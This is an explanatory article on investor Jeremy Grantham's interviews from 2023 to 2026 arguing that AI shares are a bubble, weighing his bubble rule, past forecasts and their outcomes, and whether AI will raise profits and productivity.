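# Jeremy Grantham's interviews on AI, 2023 to 2026

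## Jeremy Grantham and his interviews on AI since 2023

Jeremy Grantham is a British investor, born in 1938, who co-founded the Boston asset manager GMO in 1977 and is still its long-term investment strategist. He made his name by identifying stock market bubbles, usually well before they burst. Since mid-2023 he has discussed artificial intelligence in about twenty television, press and podcast interviews, arguing that AI shares are a bubble, that AI will not lift profits the way investors expect, and that very capable AI could endanger people.

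Grantham became cautious after losing money on two early investments. In the late 1960s, as he recalled in July 2026 in MoneyWeek's *Jeremy Grantham on long-term investing in a short-term market*, he paid $7 a share for American Raceways, a company that planned to bring Formula One racing to the United States. When the price reached $21, he sold everything else he owned and tripled his holding, partly with borrowed money. The shares rose to $100, then slumped. He then invested in a firm that planned to put a screen with option prices on every broker's desk, and that firm failed too. Others succeeded with both ideas decades later. Grantham returned to what he calls his Yorkshire instincts and bought what was cheap. He also kept the belief that a good idea can ruin its early investors, which recurs in his later remarks on AI.

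### Three bubbles and what they cost GMO

Japan came first. Japanese shares had never sold for more than 25 times yearly earnings per share (their price-earnings ratio), but in 1989 they reached 65 times. GMO had sold all its Japanese shares when the ratio was about 45 and Japan made up 45% of the index clients used to measure GMO's foreign funds. In Morningstar's *Jeremy Grantham*, the transcript of a mid-2026 podcast interview, Grantham said this cost ten percentage points a year for three years. No client left because of it. Foreign shares were new to most of them and were rising fast even without Japan.

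The American technology bubble did GMO far more damage than the Japanese one. At the end of 1997 US shares stood at 21 times earnings, level with the 1929 peak, and GMO began to sell. The ratio later rose to 35. GMO trailed its benchmarks by about six points a year, less than it had in Japan, but its clients' investment committees were now watching their home market and wanted to own what was going up. Grantham told the podcast Excess Returns, in *Full Transcript* (May 2026), that the firm lost about half its business in two and a quarter years. Its assets fell from $30 billion to $20 billion while, by his estimate, a typical successful firm grew to $50 or $60 billion. One client moved half its money from GMO to a manager who invested in fast-growing companies, and 21 months later that money was worth half as much as the money it had left with GMO.

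Then the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell by 50%, and GMO made money as it fell. New clients took GMO's assets to $165 billion within four years, but none of the old clients came back. MoneyWeek's interviewer asked whether GMO would have gone out of business if the bubble had lasted another year, and Grantham said he thought so.

His predictions about housing went better. In September 2007, he wrote in Fortune magazine that the US housing sector was in "genuine bubble territory" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Legendary investor says the AI boom masks a deeper crisis*). That July, he had predicted in a letter to clients that at least one major bank would fail. In July 2008 he told clients to abandon ship, and in March 2009, on the day the S&P 500 touched its low of 666, he published a one-page note urging them to buy again.

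Most of these figures are Grantham's recollections. By other counts, GMO's assets peaked at $155 billion in 2007. The firm now manages a little over $78 billion, according to *Investor Jeremy Grantham on AI Stocks, Long-Term Opportunities* (Smith, 2026), so it has lost about half its assets over a period in which US shares mostly rose.

That history explains his nickname, "permabear", which means someone who always expects share prices to fall. Grantham prefers "contrarian", according to Morningstar's *3 warnings for investors from the ultimate contrarian*. By his count, he has told clients to get out at once only twice, in July 2008 and January 2022, and has made two outright calls to buy, in 1982 and 2009. He admits that in between he has nearly always said the US market was overpriced. He was right about where prices would end up in Japan and technology, but two or three years early. He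 told Excess Returns that housing is "the only one we ever got right", by which he seems to mean the timing.

### How he judges a market

*Valuing AI* (2026), a paper Grantham published with the financial historian Edward Chancellor, gives GMO's definition of a bubble as a price at least two standard deviations above an asset's long-term trend, after inflation. A standard deviation measures how far values usually stray from their average or trend. A hypothetical share index with a trend value of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200 points would be in a bubble at 1,400 or above, but only expensive at 1,300. If the index fell from 1,450 immediately back to its trend, holders would lose 31%, or 27% if the fall took three years and the trend rose by 2% a year.

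If yearly values scattered around the trend in a bell curve, about one in 44 would lie that high, which is why Grantham speaks of a 44-year event. He has likened it to eight or nine reds in a row at roulette, but the odds are closer to those of five in a row. The rule uses only price, not whether the technology behind a boom is real, so Grantham can call AI world-changing and AI shares a bubble without contradicting himself.

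GMO studied more than 300 such episodes across asset classes. In a handful, including oil after 1970 and the Indian stock market as the country's economy opened up, the price never returned to trend. In large developed stock markets it always did. Grantham told Morningstar this had happened 26 times out of 26, and told Excess Returns "something like 27". This is his strongest evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because stock markets tend to boom and crash together, so the 26 cases amount to fewer than 26 separate tests. The rule also can't be used to predict when a market will fall, since one that is two standard deviations above trend can rise to three, as Japan's did. Grantham also concedes that the US market's decline from its December 2021 peak stopped short of the trend, which had not happened before.

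The statistics reflect mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high or low prices and profit margins to return to their long-run level. Grantham attributes it to competition. High profits attract capital, new capacity follows, and prices fall. He recalls that chemical companies in the 1960s would each build another polypropylene plant as soon as they started to make money, which crushed their margins. Conversely, losses drive capital away until shortages appear and profits recover.

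He found a similar rise and fall in share prices when he and his colleagues compiled, by hand, an index of small American companies going back to 1925. By 1974 small companies' shares were at about half their usual price relative to large companies' shares, and over the following years they beat the large ones by some 115%. More recently, at the start of 2025, he was recommending shares outside the United States as cheap. He told MoneyWeek that by July 2026 emerging markets had risen 60% and the S&P 500 23%.

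The idea that valuations return to their historical average has fared poorly in the American market. Until 1997 US shares had never sold for more than 21 times earnings, and since then they have seldom sold for less. One of the hosts of Excess Returns asked Grantham whether the average had moved up. He answered that the return on capital has stayed roughly level for two centuries and could rise for good only if capital became permanently scarce, and he sees no sign of that. He concedes that a few giant companies have so far escaped the rule, and he blames weak enforcement against monopolies and the winner-take-all nature of software. Still, the exception has lasted nearly thirty years, and an investor who spent that time waiting for valuations to return to the old average would have missed most of a great bull market.

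Third, Grantham holds that investors extrapolate present conditions and almost never forecast a change in them, contrary to the common belief that the market looks ahead. In December 1974, deep in a recession, investors paid only 7.5 times depressed earnings. In March 2000 they paid 35 times record earnings. Both times they counted the same conditions twice, once in the earnings and again in the multiple. Suppose a company normally earns $10 a share and sells at 15 times earnings, or $150. In a boom it earns $13, and investors who expect the boom to last pay 23 times earnings, or $299. The price has nearly doubled on a 30% rise in profits.

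Grantham and his GMO colleague Ben Inker tested this more than 25 years ago with a model of the market's price-earnings ratio since 1925. Three current conditions explained most of its movement: profit margins, inflation and, to a much lesser extent, the steadiness of economic growth. He recalls a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match, and says he would not have believed the figure if he hadn't done the work himself. The model shows that prices follow present conditions, but it doesn't quite prove that investors neglect the future. If high margins tend to persist, as they have in America this century, today's margin is a reasonable guess at next year's. Still, if Grantham's reading is right, the price of AI shares is a poor guide to AI's prospects.

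### Why he talks about more than shares

Grantham seldom keeps to the stock market in interviews about it. He told Morningstar that he has spent the last 15 years mainly on long-term threats to society, and that the only financial subject he kept was the rise and fall of great bubbles. He started with climate change. He and his wife set up the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment in 1997, and in 2019 he committed about $1 billion, 98% of his wealth, to the cause. In 2011 he published a paper arguing that the age of cheap raw materials was over. Six or seven years ago he added toxic chemicals, especially those that disrupt hormones and, he believes, lower fertility. He says "no one wanted to hear that stuff" about the chemicals.

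Grantham sees it as his job to raise such matters with investors. In an interview quoted by MacroBusiness (2024), he said that besides bubbles, he specialises in "long-term, underrated negatives". He suspects they are underrated because optimism helped early humans survive and nobody needed to plan much further than the next winter, so people now resist news that is both unpleasant and distant. The theory is speculative, but it accounts for the way he handles AI, which falls under both specialties, as the latest great bubble and as a possible danger that markets will not price.

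Grantham is not opposed to new technology. His foundation has three quarters of its money in start-ups that might slow or reverse climate change, according to WealthTrack's *Jeremy Grantham’s Views on Climate Change, Bursting Market Bubbles and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and he calls venture capital the best part of modern capitalism.

### The interviews and the book

In 2023 Grantham discussed AI mainly as a complication to his forecast that an older bubble, in shares and housing, would finish deflating. He told the Wall Street Journal that enthusiasm for AI might hold shares up for a couple more quarters, as Business Insider's *The 'superbubble' in stocks and housing will burst* (2023) reported. InvestmentNews' *Grantham* (2023) previewed his television interview with David Rubenstein, in which he called AI very important but perhaps too late to prevent a recession. The following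 year he discussed AI alongside his other concerns. GMO's *Jeremy Grantham On The Insightful Investor Podcast* (2024) also lists cryptocurrency, climate change and population among its topics, The Investor's Podcast's *TIP650* paired AI with climate, and The Great Simplification's *Jeremy Grantham* dealt mainly with pollution and population. Where the titles of these early interviews named AI, they listed it and bubbles as separate topics. By January 2026, Merryn Talks Money's *GMO's Jeremy Grantham on buying start-ups, an AI bubble* (2026) treated the two as one subject.

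His memoir, *The Making of a Permabear*, also came out that month, and most of his interviews since then have been part of its promotion. Chancellor, who once worked at GMO, wrote it with him from about 1,200 pages of old client letters and 25 hours of conversation. Grantham could remove material but could not insist on adding it. He pushed for more on population and fertility, while Chancellor pushed for less. Grantham also wanted "permabear" in quotation marks on the cover to show that he was joking, but he was outvoted. The number of interviews in 2026 therefore reflects the book's publicity schedule at least as much as any new alarm on his part, and the same stories recur across them.

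Only some of Grantham's interviews are publicly available in full. Morningstar and Excess Returns published complete transcripts of their 2026 interviews, and The Great Simplification also offers a full transcript. WealthTrack provides a summary and the audio. MoneyWeek printed an excerpt from a longer podcast that is free to hear, while Kiplinger makes only the introduction to its interview public. Other interviews circulate mostly through secondhand reports. *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, recounts his talk with Breakingviews, and *Billionaire who called dot-com crash warns of 'major collapse'* (Kim, 2026), from Korea's Herald, covers his interview on The Diary of a CEO.

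Besides the interviews in the table, Grantham spoke to Merryn Talks Money in February 2025, Master Investor in July 2025 and Capital Allocators in March 2026. His latest interview appears to be with MoneyWeek in July 2026.

| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Main AI subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | WealthTrack, Consuelo Mack | AI's possible effect on the economy |
| July 2023 | Wall Street Journal | AI rally delays the end of an older bubble |
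| 17 August 2023, aired 5 September | Bloomberg Wealth, David Rubenstein | AI too late to prevent a recession |
| By February 2024 | The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens | Little; mainly population and pollution |
| February 2024 | ThinkAdvisor | AI's long-term outlook |
| March 2024 | Insightful Investor, Alex Shahidi | AI alongside bubbles and mean reversion |
| 2024 | The Investor's Podcast, Clay Finck | AI and the rise in share prices |
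| October 2024 | The Long View, Christine Benz and Dan Lefkovitz | Euphoria as a sign of a bubble |
| 19 January 2026 | Merryn Talks Money, Merryn Somerset Webb | The AI bubble and what follows if it bursts |
| 12 April 2026 | Fortune, Nick Lichtenberg | AI as a "bubble within a bubble" |
| 15 April 2026 | ThinkAdvisor | The AI bubble in a dangerous world |
| May 2026 | Excess Returns | AI sets the technology giants against each other |
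| June 2026 | Breakingviews, Peter Thal Larsen | How long the giants' profits can last |
| 8 June 2026 | Kiplinger, Anne Kates Smith | AI shares and patience |
| June 2026 | Odd Lots | Big Tech's changed position |
| Mid-2026 | The Long View, Amy Arnott | SpaceX's share sale as AI hype; lack of controls on AI |
| 25 June 2026 | The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett | AI as the biggest bubble in history |
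| 26 July 2026 | MoneyWeek, Andrew Van Sickle | AI compared with the railways |

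## Are AI shares a bubble?

Grantham thinks AI shares are a bubble because AI is important. He thinks bubbles form around important inventions, whereas most people associate them with bad ideas or frauds. He explained his reasoning most fully in *How to Spot a Market Bubble* (Benz and Lefkovitz, 2024). In his account, when nobody doubts that an invention will change the world, far too much money goes into it, some of it to charlatans, and companies build more than their customers will pay for. Returns fall and share prices crash. A few surviving companies then recover, and the invention still changes the world.

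### Railways, the internet and Amazon

British railways are his main example. By his count, promoters planned eight lines between Manchester and Liverpool when one or two would have been enough. Chancellor gives firmer numbers in his half of *Valuing AI*. Railway investment in the 1840s peaked at around 7% of Britain's national income. Revenue and traffic had to grow at least fivefold in five years, or 38% a year, for the 8,000 miles of newly authorised track to earn the 10% return that investors expected. Railway shares lost more than 65% of their value in the second half of the decade.

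Grantham exaggerated when he said that "everyone lost their shirts" on railways, in a podcast that Hall wrote up for Bloomberg in February 2025. The first lines, in the 1820s, had no competitors and earned monopoly-like profits. The heavy losses fell on people who bought shares during the mania.

The internet followed a similar course. Traffic was doubling once a year, but telecoms companies justified laying huge amounts of fibre-optic cable by claiming that it doubled every hundred days, or rose twelvefold each year. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment and was briefly the world's most valuable company, took 25 years to regain its peak share price.

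Grantham's favourite example is Amazon, because the company succeeded and its shares still fell 92% after rising several times over in 1999. A share that goes from 10 to 65 and then loses 92% ends at 5.2, about half its starting price, and must rise 12.5-fold to reach 65 again. Amazon's shares did recover, and the newsletter writer Mark Jeftovic calculates in *When The Monetary Laws Of Physics Change* that someone who bought at the very top now has about 47 times their money. But that buyer had to pick Amazon, and Grantham reckons that about 80% of the internet shares of the time ceased to exist. Someone who put equal sums into Amazon and 49 other internet shares at the peak, and lost everything on the other 49, would now have slightly less than they started with.

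Grantham draws these precedents from inventions famous for their crashes. Antibiotics and the shipping container also changed the world, but without a well-known mania. He partly answers this objection in remarks ThinkAdvisor reported in January 2026, saying that an invention must be obvious as well as important to set off a mania. AI qualifies because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot.

The South Sea Bubble of 1720, which Grantham often brings up, fits his theory badly, because a great bubble evidently doesn't need a great invention. Chancellor calls the South Sea Company essentially a fraud, and says most of the nearly two hundred companies that sprang up around it were outright scams. Grantham told MoneyWeek that historians a century from now will write about this moment the way they write about that bubble. But even if AI is a great invention, whether today's prices are too high depends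 on what investors are paying and what they will get.

### What the prices show

GMO's definition of a bubble, two standard deviations above trend, works for the US market as a whole. Most AI companies are too young to have a long-term trend, so *Valuing AI* also compares the boom with ten features of past technology manias. Chancellor takes these features from a 2001 book by the investor Alasdair Nairn.

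The closest match to past bubbles is in valuations. In January 2026 the US market's Shiller P/E, or CAPE, was 40, meaning share prices were 40 times average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880. It reached 32.6 before the 1929 crash and 43.5 in early 2000. J.P. Morgan estimated that 30 AI-linked companies accounted for 44% of the S&P 500's value, and the software company Palantir was valued at more than 100 times its yearly sales.

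Other features matched less well. AI start-ups were raising money privately, whereas earlier manias brought a flood of new shares to the public. SpaceX's flotation in June 2026 has since partly changed that. Chancellor also found few clear cases of fraud. The paper listed immature technology as another feature, citing experts who thought language models were nearing their limits. Models have improved a lot since, so this point now looks weak.

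Grantham cares about valuation because a higher price means a lower return for the buyer. Briefly's *Jeremy Grantham says AI is 'obviously a bubble' and stocks could plunge* reports that he calls it an "iron law" that when the price doubles, the return from then on halves. For example, an asset that pays 4 a year yields 4% to someone who buys it at 100 and 2% to someone who buys it at 200. The return halves exactly only if the payment stays at 4. If the payment grows by 3% a year indefinitely and the price keeps pace, the buyer at 100 earns 7% and the buyer at 200 earns 5%. If AI doubles the payment to 8, the buyer at 200 gets a 4% yield.

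GMO has had one striking success with this kind of reasoning. In January 2000 it predicted that the S&P 500 would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade. The prediction seemed outlandish then, but the index actually lost 3.5% a year.

### ChatGPT and the bubble of 2021

Grantham told Fortune (2026) that the AI boom is a "bubble within a bubble". The outer bubble peaked at the end of 2021 and then began to deflate as bubbles usually do. During 2022 the S&P 500 fell by 25%, fast-growing companies by 35%, and the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) by almost half. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he says the seven began lifting the whole market the next day. He has compared ChatGPT's release to someone inventing cheap fusion power in 1932, in the middle of the Depression.

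The dates only partly fit his account. The S&P 500 hit its low in October 2022 and had already risen about 14% when ChatGPT came out on 30 November. It fell 6% in December, and Nvidia fell further. His account fits 2023 better. He told Benz and Lefkovitz that a few very large companies associated with AI made all the gains that year, while other shares drifted lower for ten months.

Wallstreetcn's *Value Investing Legend Grantham* (2026) quotes Grantham as saying that without AI, US shares could have fallen 40%, with a deep recession as early as 2023. Nobody can check that, and falling inflation is a rival explanation for why it didn't happen. US inflation peaked in June 2022 and dropped steadily over the following year. The model that Grantham built with Inker would predict higher share prices as inflation fell, with or without AI, which gives some reason to doubt his claim.

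### His forecasts and what followed

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Grantham wrote that the summer's rally was the kind that typically interrupts a great bubble's collapse, as Fortune (2022) reported. The S&P 500 fell roughly another 10% by October. His market forecasts have been less accurate since.

In June 2023, Grantham told WealthTrack that he had cut his odds of a crash from 85%, which he called "ridiculously high", to about 70% because of a "mini-bubble" in AI. He still expected shares and profit margins to fall, and said there was "a year or two" for this to happen before AI had real effects (Pringle, 2023, *Legendary investor Jeremy Grantham says the stock market has a 70% chance*). That gave his forecast a rough deadline of mid-2025.

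He was gloomier about the economy that August, when he told Bloomberg's David Rubenstein that he expected falling share prices and a recession running "perhaps deep into next year". InvestmentNews noted that he had earlier put the S&P 500's trend value at about 3,200 for the end of 2023, more than 1,000 points below where the index then stood. In February 2024 he told ThinkAdvisor to expect at least a mild recession and a tough year for shares. He advised investors to "avoid U.S. stocks" and suggested Japan and emerging markets instead. The US economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024.

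By January 2026 Grantham had stopped giving dates. He put the chances that AI will not bust at "slim to none" and guessed that Nvidia would lead the fall. But he also wrote that month that the usual signs of a top were "not yet evident". The main sign, in his view, is that the most speculative shares collapse while dependable companies do well. In May he still thought the bubble had not reached its last stage, according to IBTimes UK's *Jeremy Grantham Warns Of Brutal Market Crash*.

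A month later he sounded more urgent. On The Diary of a CEO he said the collapse would certainly come within a few years and possibly within days, weeks or months (Herald Business). He told CNBC that this was the most expensive market in American history, with shares worth 235% of the country's yearly output (Cabili, 2026, *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks*). That ratio somewhat overstates how expensive shares are, because large American companies earn much of their profit abroad. Judging by his remarks, his mood had changed because of SpaceX's flotation, which was not among the signs he had listed in January.

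The Diary of a CEO interview also produced a widely repeated figure of 70%, and reports differ on what it referred to. Miami Herald's *Wall Street veteran warns of epic stock market crash* said the most expensive AI shares could fall by as much as 70% if the bubble bursts. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Own US Stocks'* (2026) presented the figure as a possible fall in the American market.

The narrower version fits his method better. If the trend value has grown by 5% a year including inflation, it stood near 3,600 in mid-2026, about half the level of the S&P 500. A full return to trend would be a fall of about 50%. If Nvidia fell 70% from its late-June price of $193.75, it would trade at about $58, still more than three times its price of $16.89 on the day ChatGPT came out.

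| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 70% chance of a crash, with "a year or two" for the bubble to deflate | Over two years the S&P 500 rose 39% and Nvidia nearly quadrupled |
| August 2023 | Recession perhaps deep into 2024, with falling share prices | No recession; by the end of 2024 the S&P 500 was up 35% and Nvidia had tripled |
| February 2024 | A tough year; avoid US shares | In 2024 the S&P 500 rose 23% and Nvidia 171% |
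| January 2026 | Chances that AI will not bust "slim to none" | By late June the S&P 500 was up by less than a tenth on the year and Nvidia by 4% |
| June 2026 | Collapse within a few years, possibly within days | No collapse by early December 2026 |

The first forecast gave a 70% chance, so it proves little on its own. But anyone who sold American shares and held cash because of the first three forecasts missed one of the strongest rallies on record.

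### His answers to the critics

In June 2026, CNBC host Joe Kernen told Grantham he had done "a great disservice" to anyone who had listened to him over the past twenty years. In Jeftovic's account of the exchange, Grantham replied that shares had been in a bull market since 2009 and that the real test would be the next bear market.

One of the better defences Grantham has offered elsewhere is that he has told investors to sell immediately only twice, and that calling a market overpriced is not the same as predicting a collapse. The 2008 call was superb. The January 2022 call was right for nine months, but he never told investors to buy back in, and by mid-2026 the S&P 500 was more than 50% above its level when he made the call. The distinction between "overpriced" and "sell" is also harder to defend when he tells ordinary savers "Don't own US stocks".

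His advice on foreign shares has held up better. "You should be judged on what you do own," he told Morningstar, and the markets he recommended have beaten America's since early 2025. In 2024 emerging markets rose by only about 5%, against 23% for the S&P 500. But by the figures he gave in that interview, emerging markets then gained 57% in 18 months, against 27% for US shares. Someone who moved into emerging markets at the start of 2024 was therefore up about 65% by mid-2026, against 56% for US shares. This is some evidence that he can spot a relative bargain. It is weaker evidence about an AI bubble, because some of those gains came from AI too. The largest company in the main emerging-market index is TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips.

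### Are the earnings real?

Many analysts think the prices of AI shares are justified. BlackRock argues that today's technology giants have real profits and widespread adoption, which most internet companies lacked in 1999. Morgan Stanley expects productivity gains to spread beyond the largest companies. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, said that today's leading companies "actually have earnings".

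By August 2026 some of the optimists had changed their view. *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs, who saw no valuation bubble in technology but thought "there may be an earnings bubble". Peter Berezin of BCA Research had argued much the same for months. They mean that share prices look reasonable relative to current profits, but those profits may not last.

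*Valuing AI* describes one way this can happen. When a large technology company spends $60 billion on chips, the seller reports its whole profit on the order at once, while the buyer might spread the cost over six years at $10 billion a year. Profits across the market rise as long as the spending keeps growing, and drop when it stops. Oppenheimer and Berezin thus nearly agree with half of Grantham's complaint about double counting, that profits are too high. Unlike them, he also thinks price-earnings ratios are too high.

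Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, answered "He's right" when told on The Diary of a CEO that Grantham saw the biggest investment bubble in American history. Dalio reasons from many of the same historical episodes, so his agreement is hardly independent confirmation. But he also identifies triggers, which Grantham's account mostly lacks. He says bubbles burst when interest rates rise or companies issue many new shares. By then, SpaceX had already sold shares to the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI had filed to do so. An investor who buys an AI share for $100 and borrows against it may still owe the loan when everyone needs cash at once and the share sells for only $25.

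### What would count against him

Grantham's main evidence remains GMO's set of 26 stock market bubbles, all of which fell back to trend. But the rule that bubbles return to trend has no time limit. It would hold if the S&P 500 halved next year, and also if the index stood still for about 14 years while the trend caught up, which would not be a crash.

The 2021 bubble makes the rule that bubbles return to trend even harder to test. Grantham told Benz and Lefkovitz that the 2021 bubble and the AI boom were "two fairly distinct events". If so, the first ended without a return to trend, and the rule already has an exception. If the AI boom instead postponed the end of a single bubble, 2021 is not an exception, but only because that bubble has not yet ended. In January 2026 Grantham conceded that the market "may not even get back to the trend from 1900 to 2000", which is hard to reconcile with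 relying on a rule that has never failed.

His June 2026 forecast is easier to test. If "a few years" means five, he will have been wrong about the collapse unless the S&P 500 falls by a third or more by mid-2031. He expects Nvidia to lead the fall, so he would also be wrong about AI if a war or an oil shock brought the market down while Nvidia and its customers held up better than other companies.

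Grantham's case would suffer most if profits caught up with share prices. If share prices only kept pace with inflation, average profits would have to rise about 2.3-fold in real terms, and stay there, to bring the Shiller P/E down from 40 to its average of 17.6.

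## Will AI raise productivity and profits?

Grantham doesn't expect AI to raise profits anywhere near that much. He agrees it will make work far more efficient, but he thinks customers will end up with most of the gain. He also dismisses forecasts that productivity, the output of an hour's work, could grow by 10% or 20% a year. He tends not to separate these points in interviews, though someone could easily accept one and deny another.

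### A cost of doing business

GMO was among the first investment firms to buy a computer, a Prime minicomputer. Grantham told Excess Returns that the firm had an advantage for two or three years, until every rival bought one too. After that, a firm needed a computer to stay in business but earned nothing extra for having it. He told MoneyWeek that the same will happen with AI within five or ten years, and that companies will need it to avoid falling hopelessly behind but will make only ordinary profits with it.

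Suppose every company in an industry takes in 100 and spends 80, which leaves a profit margin of 20%. One of them adopts AI, cuts its costs to 70 and keeps charging 100, so its margin rises to 30%. Once the others adopt AI too, one company lowers its price to win customers and the rest have to follow. If they stop when the margin is back at 20%, the price is 87.5. Each company then makes a profit of 17.5, down from 20 before AI, and its customers save 12.5.

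Grantham expects the margin to go back to 20% because he thinks the return on capital stays level in the long run, but a level return doesn't guarantee a steady margin. Suppose the company in the example earned 20% on 100 of capital, then had to spend another 50 on data centres to cut its costs. To earn 20% on 150, it needs a profit of 30, so it must keep charging 100 and its margin stays at 30%. Grantham's conclusion is more convincing for companies that rent AI instead of building it, as most will, because the rent is one of their ordinary costs.

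Recent history is also a problem for his argument. Computers and internet access became routine expenses long ago, yet American margins rose. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI and the profits boom* that US corporate profits in the second quarter of 2026 were nearly 23% higher than a year earlier and came to 19.4% of sales, the highest share since the 1940s. Grantham blames monopoly for this century's high margins, and he expects AI to widen margins while some companies have it and others don't. The profits of 2026 are therefore consistent with his view, but we would also expect to see them if he were wrong.

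Optimists could accept Grantham's view of where margins end up and still buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Blood in the streets’*, notes that they would happily take two or three years of unusual profits and sell before things return to normal. But an investor who values shares at 20 times earnings pays 200 for an extra profit of 10 a year, which comes to only 30 if it lasts three years.

### From seven monopolies to one fight

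Grantham's other argument is about the companies that sell AI. For years, he says, each of the Magnificent Seven had a market more or less to itself. Amazon had online shopping, Tesla had electric cars, and Microsoft, Apple and Google had their own markets. They could set their prices, and they bought or crushed smaller competitors without the government intervening. Now all seven and another fifteen or so companies want to win in AI, and each thinks the winner will make more money than anyone ever has.

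In July 2025, Grantham divided the history of the Magnificent Seven into a period when each company owned an area and one in which they fight "tooth and nail", according to Hopkins in *Jeremy Grantham On The Mag 7’s AI War*. His language was more violent by the following summer. Larsen's *A stock market veteran’s view on the AI bubble* introduced their conversation as one about a "fight to the death", and Grantham told MoneyWeek that "there can only be one". He compares the companies' spending announcements to gorillas beating their chests. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Lichtenberg, or roughly 2% of US national income.

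According to 金融界's account of the interview, Grantham asked Larsen when any market had let all its main players earn huge profits at once. Cloud computing is a fairly good answer, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all made a lot of money renting out computing power. Grantham raises this case himself, but says the three understood without discussing it that none of them should start a price war, whereas AI companies are shouting at each other. But they are mostly shouting about how much they will spend, and a company can spend enormous sums and still keep its prices up if its customers have nowhere better to go.

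His picture of the seven is also too simple. Google and Meta have competed for advertising for years, and Google's Android competes with Apple's iPhone. Only four of the seven account for that $725 billion, and a fifth, Nvidia, sells them chips. Google and Amazon own shares in their rival Anthropic and rent it computers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, so some of the giants will profit even if another company's model wins.

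If the fight turns out as Grantham expects, it will be bad for shareholders and good for nearly everyone else. He thinks monopoly has slowed economic growth and held down wages. When Larsen suggested that a costly battle among the technology companies would mean capitalism was working again, he agreed completely.

### Who is making money so far

The companies that develop AI models are growing extremely fast and losing money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to a securities filing covered by Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* It had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its spending commitments, mostly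 for computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

OpenAI is further from a profit. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that its revenue had almost tripled in a year and that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. By that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in, and Anthropic about $1.03. The two companies count sales through partners differently, which makes Anthropic look better. In January, Chancellor still called Anthropic the presumptive runner-up in consumer chatbots. Despite the accounting difference, Anthropic's rise suggests that an early lead in AI is worth less than an early lead in online shopping was.

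AI developers also compete fiercely on price. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, found that Google's new model wrote software about as well as Anthropic's best public model at about half the cost per task. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed the strongest Chinese model, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best public models from any company. GMO's minicomputer kept the firm ahead for two or three years, but an AI developer that charges far more than its rivals now has perhaps a few months before customers can get something similar for less.

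Yet Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when cheaper models were easy to find. Many customers evidently pay extra for the best model, perhaps because a mistake in their software would cost them more than they would save. This is some evidence of pricing power, and better evidence that AI is enlarging the market. In the example above, a company whose price has fallen to 87.5 needs to sell only 14.3% more to make the same total profit. If AI leads to products that nobody could buy before, total profits could rise considerably even at a 20% margin. Grantham leaves this possibility out of his argument about the cost of doing business.

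Chipmakers have done best by far. In its latest quarter, Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56% of its $115.8 billion revenue (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). That profit was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Grantham calls Nvidia the man selling shovels at the peak of a gold rush and says it has "no magical monopoly power in the end". So far its power has lasted through more than three years of very strong demand, although Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips.

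Jim Covello, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, said in the bank's *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that AI developers, cloud companies and the businesses buying AI had yet to show returns on their spending, and that chipmakers couldn't go on being the only ones to gain. He thought the economics of AI looked more doubtful in June 2026 than two years earlier.

The cloud companies' margins had not fallen by mid-2025. Microsoft's operating profit rose from 42% of revenue in the year to June 2023 to 46% in the year to June 2025. But the companies will record most of the cost of their investment later. Spread over six years, the four big spenders' $725 billion will add about $120 billion a year to their costs, and the next year's investment will add more.

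Grantham's case is strongest for the model developers, who compete hard and don't yet make money, and weakest for Nvidia. It is too early to tell for the thousands of companies that use AI, since many have only begun using it. GMO is less sure than he is. Lichtenberg reports that the firm's February 2026 paper *Sink or Swim* asked whether booms in capital spending reflect wise investment or too much optimism, and gave no clear answer.

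### How fast could the economy grow?

Grantham told Morningstar that people who predict productivity growth of 10% or 20% a year "have no idea what they're talking about". He said that everything takes energy and raw materials, that every living creature has to eat, and that no amount of intelligence can change this. He has long complained that economists leave such things out. He told The Great Simplification that in their models you can make a loaf of bread with an oven and a baker but no wheat or heat.

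The 10% annual productivity growth that Grantham dismisses would be far outside experience. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average growth since 1947 at about 2% a year, and its first estimate for the year to the third quarter of 2025 was about the same. AI had not visibly changed the trend by then. The best long stretch Grantham knows of is 1935 to 1975, when by his figures American productivity grew by 3.5% a year and roughly quadrupled. At 10% a year, it would have grown 45-fold over the same forty years.

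He has some evidence that materials are getting scarcer. GMO's index of 33 important commodities fell by 70% after inflation over the twentieth century and has since tripled. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium each make up only a few thousandths of a percent of the earth's crust. The rise began in 2002, when China was building very quickly, so the index reflects a surge in demand as well as any shortage in the ground.

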